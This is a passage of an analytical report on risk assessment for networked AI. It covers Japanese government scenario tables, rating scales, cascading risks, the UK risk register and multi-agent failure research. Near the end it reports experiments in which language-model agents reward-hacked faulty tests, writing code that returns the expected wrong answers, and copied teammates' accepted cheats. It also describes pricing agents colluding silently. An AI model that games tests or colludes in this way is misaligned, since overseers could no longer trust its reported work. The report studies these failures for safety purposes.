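| Mobility | People study, work, shop and see a doctor without leaving home | People lose social skills, and communities cease to function |
| Housing | A system allocates temporary homes after a disaster | Communications fail, and victims wait longer for a home |

The council described each use case from the viewpoints of developers and providers, users, and people who benefit indirectly. It recorded benefits, risks and possible damage, and rated the risks. Each entry also covers jobs and working conditions, which the 2016 robot table did not. In the town-planning case, the council expected less work for parking attendants, patrol staff and municipal planners. The summary for each sector includes proposals for managing and communicating the risks.

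In its draft annex for 2017, the council included new risks, risks that AI makes greater, and even risks that AI reduces, if an accident could still do considerable damage. It therefore kept crashes of self-driving cars in the assessment, although it expected fewer of them. It also considered services that current law would not allow, to identify rules that might need to change.

The council concluded from the 2017 scenarios that AI systems bring larger benefits when they cooperate than when they work alone, mainly because a whole operation can then adjust in real time. It expected some jobs to disappear but thought that workers could move to more valuable tasks and that new jobs might appear. It treated warnings of mass unemployment cautiously because they relied on subjective forecasts and ignored job creation. It also reported a view that Japan's labour market was especially exposed because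 so much of the work was routine, and that workers in irregular employment could suffer most.

The 2018 conclusions are more specific. The council called for a safety net for people whom profiling puts at an unfair disadvantage in finding a job or a spouse. It wanted help for older people in learning to use AI, since they stood to gain a lot from many of the services. It also hoped that companies would actively use travel records and camera images from self-driving cars, with due regard for privacy. These points are useful to a ministry, but most concern a single service, and there is little about networks.

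### What a sector grid covers and what it misses

The method works well for finding problems where one organisation's system hands over to another's. Assessors have to name the parties to each service, so they can ask what happens if those parties misunderstand each other. The traffic-signal case involves police, private data suppliers, public information services and self-driving cars. The council noted that the signals could fail because these parties might use different protocols, data formats and decision criteria. A transport official would find this much more helpful than a general warning about complexity.

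But a grid also encourages assessors to copy entries. Failed coordination between systems or their operators appears as a risk in 21 of the 29 use cases, and the council rated it as new and of medium probability every time, in settings as different as traffic control and home cooking. The identical ratings may reflect a real common risk, or assessors may have reused an entry without asking how likely the failure was in each setting.

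The council also had trouble with its plan to keep common risks, such as security, out of the individual entries. Hacking still appears in nine of the fourteen use cases in the 2017 draft. The council allowed for this in the 2018 draft by stating only that it had left out the common risks in some cases. The details sometimes matter, because the harm hackers can do depends on the use case. They help burglars if they steal a record of when people are at home, and they endanger anyone who eats the food if they falsify data on pesticides.

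In the sector assessment, AI systems already cooperate within one field in the earlier phase, and they cooperate across fields in the later phase. The comparison between the phases is weaker than it looks because the council usually changed the service as well. Town planning goes from repairing bridges to patrolling streets, so a reader cannot tell whether a new risk comes from the wider network or from the new activity. Meal planning is closer to a fair comparison. In the earlier phase, the system only suggests recipes, and a poor suggestion leads to complaints and lost income. In the later phase, it also orders food and directs a robot cook, and the council added damage to health as a risk.

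By the 2018 report, six of the twelve fields had no sector assessment: crisis management, education, work, personal assets, leisure and money. The preliminary cases had touched on several of these, but not on work. The council could fill these gaps with more time, but other gaps come from the method itself and would remain even if the council completed all twelve fields.

The assessors begin every entry with a useful service and then ask how it might fail or leak data, so they are unlikely to think of a harmful activity that nobody offers as a service. The 2016 scenario in which a friendly robot collects money for fraudsters and scenarios in which terrorists have autonomous weapons have no natural place in a table of health, housing and mobility services. A council that wants to cover deliberate misuse has to start some of its scenarios from an attacker's goals.

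The choice of viewpoints also leaves out some of the people affected. The tables class ordinary citizens as users or indirect beneficiaries, but a passer-by whose image is recorded and shared by a shopping centre's cameras may get no benefit. Elsewhere in the 2018 report, the council defined a third party as someone whose rights or interests are affected incidentally by another person's use of AI, though it gave third parties no row in the use cases.

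Sector tables are least suited to finding problems that build up across services. If a hospital, a patrol service and a chain of shops all rely on one company's AI, an assessor could examine each service carefully and never notice that they would fail together. ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 dealt with this kind of problem in a discussion of networking separate from the sector tables. Nomura's checkpoints would not necessarily have led the assessors to it either, because they cover kinds of harm rather than how many services depend on the same system.

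## Rating a scenario and assigning the response

The 2016 council came closer to describing such a shared failure in its robot table, which includes a scenario about an attack on the cloud service behind robots. The council rated only this one of the twenty scenarios both high for likelihood and large for damage.

### One entry, field by field

ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 used the same nine fields for every scenario. It filled them in for the cloud service as follows:

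| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Category | Security |
| Scenario | Attackers hack a cloud service or similar system behind robots, and information leaks or somebody misuses the robots |
| Onset | Stage 2 |
| Likelihood | High |
| Damage | Large |
| Secondary risks | Privacy, consumer interests, crime |
| What to assess | The effects of a leak, and weak points in the cloud service's security |
| How to manage it | Keep logs for later investigation, find and fix vulnerabilities, and repeat integration tests where necessary |
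| What to communicate | Share information about the incident and explain the countermeasures |

The council expected this attack in the second stage of its forecast, when AIs link to each other, but it may come in the first. AIs already work over the internet in that stage, by the council's description, and attackers could target a service that robots use before AIs link up.

The council rated the damage as large but also listed the effects of a leak as still needing assessment. The ratings are therefore first guesses. The table has no field for the reasons behind a rating, so a later assessor can't tell which assumption to check.

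Among the management measures, logs help only after an attack, when investigators use them to work out what the attackers did. Fixing vulnerabilities stops attackers from using them to get in. Engineers would presumably repeat the integration tests because a repaired cloud service may no longer work properly with the robots. The council proposed logs and repairs but no integration tests for an attack on a single robot, so the tests are the measure added when robots are networked.

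Tests of how AIs adjust to each other on a network could be a large undertaking. One opinion that ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 collected for its final report was that they would have to span countries and suppliers.

The communication field covers only what happens after an attack, but in its general framework the council also wanted those responsible to identify their audience, publish a plan for improvements, give people access to the work and share the scenarios with society. An owner who knew the scenario in advance could ask what the robot would do without its cloud service.

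The entry also lacks a way to contain the attack. The council wanted a hijacked robot disconnected and stopped, but it proposed no similar measure for the cloud service. Containment may be harder there because shutting down the service could stop every robot that depends on it.

### The spread of the ratings

The council's ratings for all twenty scenarios combine as follows:

| Likelihood | Small damage | Medium damage | Large damage | Uncertain damage | Total |
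|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Medium | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 20 |

Ten scenarios begin in stage 1, seven in stage 2, two in stage 3 and one in stage 4. Some of the council's examples of stage 1 already existed in 2016, so half of the scenarios were about the present or the fairly near future.

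The more damaging scenarios tend to be the less likely ones. Four of the seven scenarios with large damage have a low likelihood, and no scenario combines a low likelihood with small or medium damage. This may partly be because the council had room for only two scenarios in each category, which gave it little reason to include an event that was both unlikely and fairly harmless.

The damage ratings are also higher when AIs are linked. Only one of the ten stage 1 scenarios is rated as having large damage, compared with five of the seven in stage 2. Six categories have one scenario in each of these stages. From stage 1 to stage 2, the damage rating rises in four of these categories and the likelihood rating falls in four. Security is an exception to the fall in likelihood, because the council considered an attack on the cloud service as likely as an attack on one robot, and more damaging. If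 the ratings are right, linking AIs mostly makes incidents less likely but more damaging, which is plausible, though the evidence consists of expert guesses about twelve scenarios.

The council used "uncertain" less consistently. Only one scenario has both an uncertain likelihood and uncertain damage, and it begins in stage 1, though one would expect this rating mainly for distant scenarios. In it, a service robot's profile of its user spreads to other people. The harm depends on what those people do with the information, which may be why the council declined to estimate it. But the council gave the far more speculative scenario of stray robots in stage 4 definite ratings of low likelihood and large damage.

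A June 2016 draft by the secretariat of ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 has the same ratings for all twenty scenarios as the final report. The final report emphasizes more strongly that the scenarios are a trial and adds a section on what the council learned from them.

### When each risk would appear

In April, ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 had forecast the stage at which each category of risk would appear. It wanted governments and companies to respond at the right time, keeping people safe while leaving room for innovation. Several of the June scenarios begin earlier than this forecast:

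| Category | First stage in the April forecast | Stages of the two June scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Communications network | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Opacity | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Loss of control | 4 | 1 and 1 |
| Accidents | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Crime | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| Consumer interests | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Privacy | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Dignity and autonomy | 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Democracy and government | 4 | 1 and 4 |

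In June, every category that the council had expected to appear after stage 1 had at least one scenario that came earlier than expected. The council commented on this only for loss of control, where two scenarios, hijacked firmware and a driver who has lost the skill to take over, had led it to revise its forecast. It concluded that such local cases needed a prompt response wherever people used AI network systems.

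The early scenarios in the other three categories are also simpler than what the council had in mind in April. A slow connection is enough to stop a robot, even if no other AI shares the network. In the dignity scenario, somebody can influence a user's judgement by manipulating what a robot tells them, while the council had expected systems that intervene in the brain. The early democracy scenario concerns border control, whereas the council had feared that AI would steer the political process.

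The council had found simpler risks that belonged under the same headings. It had therefore not shown that the risks it feared in April would arrive sooner. A system that escapes human control could still be a stage 4 problem, but an official who put off all work on loss of control until stage 4 would be unprepared for a hijacked robot before that.

The changes all go in the same direction because a category begins with its earliest case, so adding a scenario can make the beginning earlier but not later. A longer catalogue would probably contain more early cases. The number of scenarios also limits what the table can show about later growth. In April, for example, the council expected privacy risks to increase in stage 3, when systems could collect information from the brain, but neither of its privacy scenarios is set in that stage.

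Stages are also hard to convert into dates. The council allowed assessors to give a decade instead, but it added one ("2020s") only to the scenario in which a driver cannot take over from a malfunctioning car. A transport ministry deciding when to train inspectors would need more dates like this.

### What the scales leave open

ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 set no thresholds for its ratings and no period over which to judge likelihood.

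It also did not state whether a likelihood applies to one robot or to all of them. Suppose a country has a million household robots, each with a one in ten thousand chance of an attack in any year. A single owner faces a very small risk, but the country can expect about a hundred attacks a year. Assessors could therefore reasonably rate the likelihood of the same scenario as either "low" or "high".

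It is unclear whether the rating for later scenarios accounts for the chance that the stage itself never arrives. If stage 4 has a 30 per cent chance of arriving, and stray robots would then have a 10 per cent chance of demanding the vote, the overall chance is 3 per cent. The council's "low" could refer to either the 10 per cent or the 3 per cent.

Damage is even harder to rate on one scale, because the scenarios involve injuries, stolen money, distress and harm to democratic government. The council acknowledged a value judgement only for the robot that recreates a dead person. But its ratings also imply that manipulating somebody's decisions does more damage than a car crash, which is a value judgement too.

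The same scenario can also vary in severity. An attack on a cloud service could expose a few email addresses, or it could give criminals control of thousands of robots. The mild version is likely, and the severe one is less likely but does far more damage. A careless assessor may combine the likelihood of the mild version with the damage of the severe one, which could explain the council's ratings of "high" and "large". Assessors can avoid this by agreeing beforehand on one version to use for both ratings, such as the worst case they consider plausible.

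### Why multiplying the ratings misleads

The council did not combine its ratings into a score or rank the scenarios. A reader might be tempted to do so, since multiplying probability by loss is a common way to measure risk. Scoring each rating from 1 to 3 and multiplying the two gives these results:

| Score | Scenarios | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | High likelihood, large damage |
| 6 | 5 | High and medium, or medium and large |
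| 4 | 5 | Medium and medium |
| 3 | 5 | Low and large, or high and small |

The cloud service ranks first, which seems reasonable, but the two robot scenarios tie. The robot whose modules link up in an unplanned way has a low likelihood and large damage, so it scores 1 × 3 = 3. The robot with a faulty interface has a high likelihood and small damage, so it scores 3 × 1 = 3. By these scores, officials should worry equally about the two.

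The words behind the scores don't support this. Suppose that "high" means a 50 per cent chance and "low" a 1 per cent chance, and that small damage costs 1 million yen and large damage 10 billion. The expected loss is then 500,000 yen for the faulty interface and 200 times as much, 100 million yen, for the unplanned connections. If "low" instead means one in 100,000 and large damage costs 100 million yen, the expected loss from the unplanned connections falls to 1,000 yen, and the expected loss from the interface is 500 times as large. The council's ratings are compatible with both sets of figures.

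The choice of scores can also reverse a ranking. On the scale above, a level 3 car whose driver cannot take over scores 2 × 2 = 4, so it ranks above the unplanned connections, which score 1 × 3 = 3. But large damage may be much more than three times as bad as small damage. If each step up in damage counts ten times as much as the one before, the scores for damage become 1, 10 and 100. The car then scores 2 × 10 = 20 and the unplanned connections score 1 × 100 = 100, so their order reverses even though the information about both scenarios is the same.

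This matters particularly for the council's table because so many of its damaging scenarios are unlikely. Four of the seven scenarios with large damage are in the lowest group, next to the faulty interface. Another four scenarios have no score because at least one of their ratings is "uncertain". An official who worked down the list by score might never reach them.

### How the UK selects and rates national risks

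The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) also assesses likelihood and potential impact, but for a much wider range of dangers. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment and is intended for people who prepare for emergencies, including those in businesses and voluntary organisations.

The government limits the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* to serious national risks. An earlier online edition required a risk to have a substantial impact on safety, security or critical systems at a national level. The robot dog that stops singing would clearly fail this test. The attack on the cloud service might pass if enough people depended on the robots. Readers can infer the minimum severity of an entry from such a threshold, whereas the Japanese table includes both a confusing interface and the breakdown of a traffic system.

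The Cabinet Office distinguished malicious risks from accidents and natural hazards, while the Japanese council grouped hijacked firmware and drivers' lost skills under "loss of control". Separating the two risks would help in rating their likelihood, because accident records can show how often drivers fail to react, but attackers may change their methods once people defend against the old ones.

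The 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register appeared on 14 July. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, its new scenarios include cyber-attacks on digital infrastructure, water systems and police systems, and a mass IT outage like the one involving the security company CrowdStrike. A new section covers interference in democracy. The attack on digital infrastructure is the closest to the Japanese cloud scenario, although it does not have to involve robots or AI.

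AI entered the register in 2023. Tech Monitor reported that the government had identified it as a strategic risk, and that critics accused ministers of not knowing how to respond. The government called AI a chronic risk in the 2025 edition. The Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers these long-lasting problems, which also include organised crime and reliance on global supply chains. The register is the main assessment of acute risks, which call for an emergency response.

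In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the government kept all risks under review so that it had the most appropriate scenarios for emergency preparedness, and he referred to the existing treatment of AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AI also plays a part in the acute risks. Defence Online (2026) linked the July update, which added seven risks, to AI's role in making cyber-attacks more sophisticated and widespread.

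The chronic label suits some of the Japanese scenarios, such as drivers losing their skills over years, which a ministry can address with courses and tests. It suits a sudden loss of control less well. If somebody took over a large number of robots at once, the authorities would have to act within hours, and they could not work out from a general analysis of AI which service to shut down. The Japanese method of writing a specific scenario for each risk is more useful here, even if the ratings are rough.

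### The case for rough ratings

More precise ratings might not have been better. In 2016 the council had hardly any records of accidents with linked robots, so a figure such as 7 per cent would have implied knowledge that nobody had. A rough scale also lets experts record that they agree the chance of an attack is high, even if they disagree about whether it is 30 or 60 per cent.

Officials can also use rough ratings to compare some scenarios without multiplication. The attack on the cloud service has the highest rating for both likelihood and damage, so it belongs ahead of every other scenario with two definite ratings, whatever numbers the words stand for. The scenario in which several AIs jointly control one robot in an opaque way has medium likelihood and large damage, so it belongs ahead of the unplanned connections, which are less likely and equally damaging. But officials cannot tell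 from the ratings whether the unplanned connections matter more than the faulty interface. To decide, they would need better evidence, or they would have to choose openly between preventing rare disasters and preventing frequent nuisances.

All this assumes that the assessors mean the same thing by the same words. Even a rough scale can have definite limits. For instance, a council could define "low" as less than a 1 per cent chance that the event happens somewhere in the country within five years, "medium" as 1 to 10 per cent, and "high" as anything higher. It could rate injuries, financial losses and effects on rights separately. The assessors would still be guessing, but they could compare their guesses, and a later council could find out which ones were wrong.

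The "uncertain" option is also worth keeping. Without it, an assessor who has no idea may choose "medium", and readers will take this for a considered judgement. An "uncertain" rating would be more useful if the assessor added what information was missing. For the leaked health profile, that might be how often employers or insurers obtain such profiles and act on them.

### Choosing the response

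The council mostly chose responses to suit the kind of problem, and the ratings seem to have made little difference. It considered it highly likely that a robot would freeze because of a slow network, and proposed finding the cause and repeating integration tests where necessary. It proposed the same for unplanned connections, which it considered unlikely but more damaging. It also gave identical advice on communication for five scenarios.

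The response includes logging in six scenarios and integration testing in four. Many of the other measures require rules or services. For the robot that collects money for fraudsters, the council suggested registering robots and making them display an ID. A user who receives unwanted goods from a drone should have somewhere to complain and a way to restrict the drone's access to the home.

Some measures would solve only part of the problem. For the singing robot dog, the council suggested data portability, which lets users take their data to another provider. This would help the owner only if another company's service worked with the same dog. The response to a breakdown of the traffic system is more practical, because the council wanted people to prepare for manual operation. A similar fallback would have been useful in the cloud scenario.

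The council made its strictest proposal for one of the least likely scenarios, a revolt of stray robots. It suggested considering limits, set in advance, on the development of AI that might rebel against people. It also wanted an early debate on whether the state should ban robots that are close to human clones in principle, or allow them and regulate them afterwards. Acting early on an unlikely scenario makes sense if the damage would be hard to undo, but the table has no field for reversibility, so readers can't tell whether this was the council's reason.

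The table also has no field for a response's cost or its chance of success. An official who could fund only one measure could not tell from the table whether better logs or compulsory driving courses would prevent more harm. The opinions in the final report include a warning that listing risks might delay the response to unlisted ones, and a view that people should be able to change their responses quickly as circumstances change. Measures that work against several kinds of trouble, such as logs or a way to disconnect a robot safely, would address both concerns better than a measure for a single scenario.

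The council's risk management framework first identifies who manages the risk and whose interests are involved, but none of the management fields lists who should carry out a measure. In the cloud scenario, the service's operator would probably hold the logs, the robot's manufacturer would have to repair its software, and the integration tests would need both companies. If nobody assigns these tasks before an attack, each company can wait for the other to act.

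## Combining scenarios and tracing secondary risks

An attack on the cloud service behind a fleet of robots may cause harm well beyond the robots. The 2016 council, ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議, recorded such further effects as secondary risks. Its framework for the scenarios gives the example of a hacked self-driving car that causes a traffic accident.

Only the secondary risks column of the robot table connects the scenarios. The council filled it in for 17 of the 20 scenarios and left it blank for the singing robot dog, the leaked health profile and the copy of a dead person. The health profile blank is odd, because the council wrote that such information could lead to discrimination. Perhaps it counted discrimination as part of the scenario. Either way, a scenario with a blank could still lead to further harm.

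### A table of links

The council listed secondary risks one scenario at a time and did not combine them. The table below was calculated for this report from the council's entries. Each row is the category where the trouble begins, and each column is a category the council listed as a consequence. Each number is how many of the row's two scenarios have that consequence.

| From | Security | Network | Opacity | Loss of control | Accidents | Crime | Consumers | Privacy | Dignity | Democracy |
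|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | | | | | | 2 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Network | 2 | | | 2 | 2 | | | | | |
| Opacity | 2 | | | 2 | 2 | | | | | |
| Loss of control | | | | 1 | 1 | | | | | |
| Accidents | 1 | 1 | | 1 | | | | | | |
| Crime | | | | | | | 1 | | 1 | 1 |
| Consumers | 1 | | | | | 1 | | 1 | | |
| Privacy | | | | | | | 1 | | | |
| Dignity | | | | | | | | | | 1 |
| Democracy | | | | 1 | | 1 | | | | |
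| **Categories leading here** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Of the 24 links, eight appear in both of a category's scenarios and 16 appear in only one. One link runs from loss of control back to itself, because the council thought that a robot with hijacked firmware could make other robots stop or go out of control.

The table omits two consequences because they fit none of the ten categories: the loss of a hijacked robot's work while it is out of action, and the loss of transport when a self-driving car fails. In both cases, as in that of the singing dog's owner, people suffer because they depend on a service.

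In the table, loss of control and security each follow from four other categories, more than any other category does, and loss of control also leads to itself. This is some reason to invest in ways of disconnecting robots and closing security holes, since these would help with problems that began in other categories. It is not a strong reason, because the table counts the links between categories but doesn't measure how often one problem leads to another.

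No risk is listed as leading to opacity. This fits the view that opacity is a condition that makes other harms more likely, but it is probably also a gap. For example, an intruder could delete a robot's logs, and nobody could then establish why the robot moved as it did.

Each of the other nine categories can lead to the other eight through a chain of links, but this depends on some of the weakest entries. For example, the route from security to the communications network has five links and passes through crime, democracy, loss of control and accidents. The link from democracy to loss of control comes only from the unlikely scenario of the stray robots. Without that scenario, network trouble, loss of control and accidents can still lead to the other six categories, but none of those six can lead back to these three.

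The council left out a more plausible link. Its example of a secondary risk was a hacked car that causes an accident, but it did not list accidents as a consequence in either of its security scenarios. Adding this link would shorten the route from security to the network from five steps to two, and would reconnect the two groups without relying on stray robots.

Nearly half of the links also cross the council's division between functional risks and legal and rights risks. Six run from functional risks to legal ones, and five run the other way. If a ministry gave the functional risks to its engineers and the legal ones to its lawyers, neither team would be responsible for these links.

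### Following one chain

Four links, all taken from the council's entries, connect a slow network to a possible loss of human control over robots. In the first scenario, a slow network makes a household robot freeze, and the council listed security as a secondary risk. In a security scenario, attackers break into a robot, and the council listed crime as a consequence. In a crime scenario, one person commits a crime through another person's brain connection, which the council thought could affect democracy. In a democracy scenario, stray robots demand the vote, and humans may lose control of them.

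This chain is a poor basis for planning. Each link goes from a specific event to a category, and the next link starts from a different event in that category. The crime that follows a break-in is more likely to be theft or fraud than the hijacking of somebody's brain, and a hijacked brain has nothing to do with discarded robots. The dates don't match either, because the council's forecast puts the slow network and the break-in in its first stage, the brain connection in its third and the stray robots in its fourth.

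A coherent chain can also be very unlikely. If each of four links holds one time in ten, the whole chain follows from the first event only once in 10,000 cases. The council rated the likelihood of its scenarios but not of the links between them, so a reader can't tell a near-certain consequence from a remote one. Assessors would also have to judge each link assuming the earlier events had happened, because an attacker who has taken over one robot may find the next one much easier.

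Some of the loops in the table also don't represent real feedback. The links from accidents to loss of control and from loss of control to accidents both come from two nearly identical scenarios about drivers of level 3 cars. The council listed the heading of each scenario as a consequence of the other, even though the two would be a single crash on the road.

Chains of risks are more convincing within a single scenario than across categories. In the entry on the infected robot dog, each step from the neglected update to the burglary makes the next one possible. Links between categories are better used to raise questions. For instance, an official who sees that network trouble can lead to a security risk could ask whether a robot that loses its connection also stops checking who is giving it orders.

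### The council's finding on cascades

The council (ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議) concluded from the secondary risks that if an AI or robot on a network suffers a security failure, a loss of control or an accident, similar problems may spread through the network to other AIs and robots. It therefore called for efforts to deal with such chains of problems at the level of the whole AI network system.

This is sensible, but it goes further than the entries do. The council listed loss of control as a consequence of itself, but did not do the same for security or accidents. The scenario in which self-driving cars share false information gives some further support, since the trouble passes from car to car. The council presumably also relied on general knowledge, such as the fact that computer viruses had been spreading between machines for decades.

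A system-wide response is harder to define. The council's remedy for hijacked firmware, disconnecting and stopping the robot, may be enough for one machine. If a false update has reached 100,000 robots, owners acting individually can't disconnect them in time, so the manufacturer or network operator would have to do it for them. But some of the robots may be lifting patients in care homes, and stopping them all at once could do more harm than the hijackers would. Someone has to be able to assess both risks and have the authority to decide whether to stop the robots.

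The table does not assign this role, but the council's list of future tasks includes some of the necessary questions. ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 wanted researchers to assess the risk that many different AIs sharing a network would cause unintended events. It also wanted them to study who should hold which rights of control within a system, whether splitting a network into virtual sections could help control the AIs on it, and how to keep control when part of the network is cut off. This last question matters because disconnecting a hijacked robot may also remove the operator's only means of steering it.

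The council noted that the Council on Competitiveness – Nippon, a private Japanese industry body that makes technology policy proposals, had started a two-year project in May 2016 on how autonomous AIs could adjust their behaviour to each other by communicating and negotiating. Such coordination might prevent some cascades, but it would also give the AIs another channel through which problems could spread.

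### Two ways to repair the table

Forecasters use cross-impact analysis to estimate how one event changes the chance of another. Applying it to the robot table would link scenarios instead of categories, which would remove the chain from a slow network to a robot revolt. Twenty scenarios give 380 possible links, since each could affect the other 19. Most of these effects would be close to zero, and assessors could start with the consequences the council had already listed.

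The method also exposes ratings that contradict each other. Suppose experts estimate a 20 per cent chance of a serious attack on the cloud service within five years. They put the chance of a wave of burglaries using data from robots at 30 per cent if the attack happens and 5 per cent if it doesn't. The overall chance of the burglaries is then 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10, or 10 per cent. If the same experts had rated the burglaries separately at 2 per cent, they would have to change one of their estimates.

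The 2016 table also can't show when two things have to go wrong together. Engineers do this with fault trees, starting with the accident and working backwards, asking at each point whether one cause is enough or several have to coincide. For the level 3 car, a crash requires both a malfunction and a driver who fails to take over. Either blocked controls or lost skill is enough to make the driver fail.

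Suppose the car malfunctions once in 10,000 journeys. In 2 per cent of these cases the controls prevent the driver from taking over, and in another 8 per cent the driver lacks the skill to do so. The car then crashes about once in 100,000 journeys, and driving courses could prevent at most four fifths of the crashes. Estimates like these would help a ministry choose between courses for drivers and stricter rules for manufacturers, which the council's table does not do.

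Either method would have required more work than was justified for a trial catalogue, and the figures would still have been guesses. Both methods also share a weakness with the original table, because assessors have to identify the events, including the fault that a fault tree starts from, before they can connect them.

### Harm when no part fails

Some harm comes from how systems react to each other, even though each does what its designers wanted. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) of Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, studied such cases in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*. They define emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its individual components, because it arises from their interaction. They call a risk systemic if it could seriously impair a system that combines people and technology, or damage social values or goods.

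They developed one scenario about a smart grid, an electricity network in which software agents trade power and balance supply with demand. They assumed AI agents at every level, from household appliances to the trade between countries. Trouble begins with a favourable weather forecast:

1. Several trading agents read the forecast as good news and buy electricity contracts, which raises the price a little.
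2. Other agents and human traders who follow price movements notice the rise and buy too.
3. The trade press reports the rising price, which attracts more buyers.
4. The price loses touch with the cost of generating electricity, until a power station fails or traders take their profits, and it collapses.

The forecast may have been correct, and each agent followed a strategy that could make money on an ordinary day. An assessor using the 2016 table would not know which row to start from, because nobody hacked anything, the network worked, and no agent was out of its owner's control. The council came closest with its example of self-driving cars that "resonate", but it also listed false information as a possible cause and did not explain how the resonance would work.

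A second pattern in the grid involves two companies whose software sets prices. One program raises its price slightly. The other could undercut it but has learned that matching the rise is more profitable, so it raises its price too. The higher price proves profitable for the first program, which keeps it. Customers pay as if the companies had formed a cartel, though no manager agreed to fix prices. Darius and colleagues cite a simulation of electric-car charging companies in which Paudel and Das found moderate collusion of this kind.

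The evidence for these price effects is stronger than the evidence for a blackout. Herding has occurred in financial and oil markets, but the claim that an unstable electricity price could make the physical grid fail rests mostly on analogy. The researchers also caution that mature trading agents would not follow a price upwards indefinitely, but they think even a short phase of imitation could do damage.

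They sort such patterns with a typology by the researcher Jochen Fromm that depends on feedback, meaning an effect of the whole system on its own parts. Simple emergence has no such feedback, as in a mechanical clock. Weak emergence does, and the system may settle down if some of the feedback dampens change, or run away if all of it reinforces change. Herding and silent collusion are runaway cases. In multiple emergence, many feedback loops work at once, as in a market where some agents follow trends, others bet against them, and a few fake a trend with small purchases to lure the followers. The researchers left out Fromm's last type, strong emergence, which covers the appearance of wholly new systems such as life or culture.

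They also designed a diagram language called Agentology, which has two kinds of diagram. The first shows who deals with whom, with different symbols for predictable software, unpredictable software and people, and different lines for passing on information, communicating and coordinating through the environment. The second shows processes over time. Solid arrows give the sequence, dashed arrows show feedback, and upward arrows show several small processes combining into a large one. In the diagram of the rising electricity price, four boxes at the bottom feed into "herding" at the top, and a dashed arrow leads back down.

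The 2016 table cannot record the combination of scenarios or the feedback. A diagram can show both, but it does not show how strong the feedback is, which determines whether a price rises for an hour or a week. The researchers acknowledge that a system's structure indicates only what form an effect may take and does not predict the effect itself.

The other scenario concerns social welfare. An authority's agent rates a benefits applicant as a fraud risk, partly because of where the applicant lives. Other authorities receive the label "high risk" without the data behind it. Their agents have learned from similar data and reach similar conclusions, which look like independent confirmation. Investigators then concentrate on people with that label and so find more irregularities among them, which appears to confirm the label. Over time the agents create a social ranking that no legislature approved,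 and the applicant can't find out where it began.

This scenario draws on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that operated only in poor neighbourhoods. As far as the researchers know, no welfare state yet uses networks of interacting agents in this way, and they do not claim that the scenario will come true. The scenario is a less pure case than the electricity market because the first assessment is arguably a fault in itself, which the interaction then makes permanent and hard to see. The 2016 council could have entered this kind of consequence in the blank field for its leaked health profile.

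In an experiment by Piatti and colleagues, whom Darius and colleagues cite, groups of language-model agents shared a resource that would run out if they took too much. Even the best of the fifteen models tested kept the resource going in fewer than 54 per cent of cases. But in another experiment, by Altmann and colleagues, two agents that could not communicate kept blocking each other in a narrow passage. A government that splits its networks to stop cascades might therefore cause other failures.

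*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) divides such problems into three failure modes. Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible goals fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents' goals clash, as when a rescue system demands too much for its own users after a disaster. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate in ways that harm others, such as the electricity customers.

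One of their case studies is about failures of "zero-shot" coordination in driving, where agents have to cooperate without having practised together. For example, one make of car might move left to let an ambulance through while another moves right. Each rule is safe among cars of the same make, so each make would pass a test on its own, but together they would block the road. An inspector would find no mistake in either car alone. Finding the problem would require testing the two makes together, which is a good argument for the integration tests that the 2016 council wanted to run across suppliers.

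Hammond and colleagues treat the conditions that make failures more likely separately from the failures themselves. They list seven such risk factors:

- information asymmetries
- network effects
- selection pressures
- destabilising dynamics
- problems of commitment and trust
- emergent agency, where a group of agents acts like a single new one
- multi-agent security

An official can look for these conditions before anything has gone wrong, but has to begin with an incident to use the council's column of secondary risks.

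### Measuring how a behaviour spreads

In July 2026, OpenAI agents used a shared message board in a security incident. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* described unwanted behaviour that seemed to have spread through the group, though it was not yet clear how strongly. Experiments can answer such questions better than incidents because the experimenter can change one condition at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

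The behaviour was reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or tailor their code to them, and told them to report any task they could not complete. An agent could act honestly by failing the test or reporting the problem, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

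Agents working alone cheated in 7 per cent of cases. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their submissions, labelled "accepted" if they passed the tests and "rejected" if they failed. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

This result puts a number on a link, where the 2016 table has only a mark or a blank. It also shows that testing agents separately could badly mislead an assessor. The lone agents' results would justify a fairly low likelihood rating for cheating, but the same model with the same rule cheated nearly every time once it could see a bad example.

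In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of team members cheated without an outside cheat to prompt them. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Few designers would regard that sentence as a hazard, but 30 of 68 single agents cheated when they read it. Only 4 of 68 team members cheated when they saw an empty record without the sentence.

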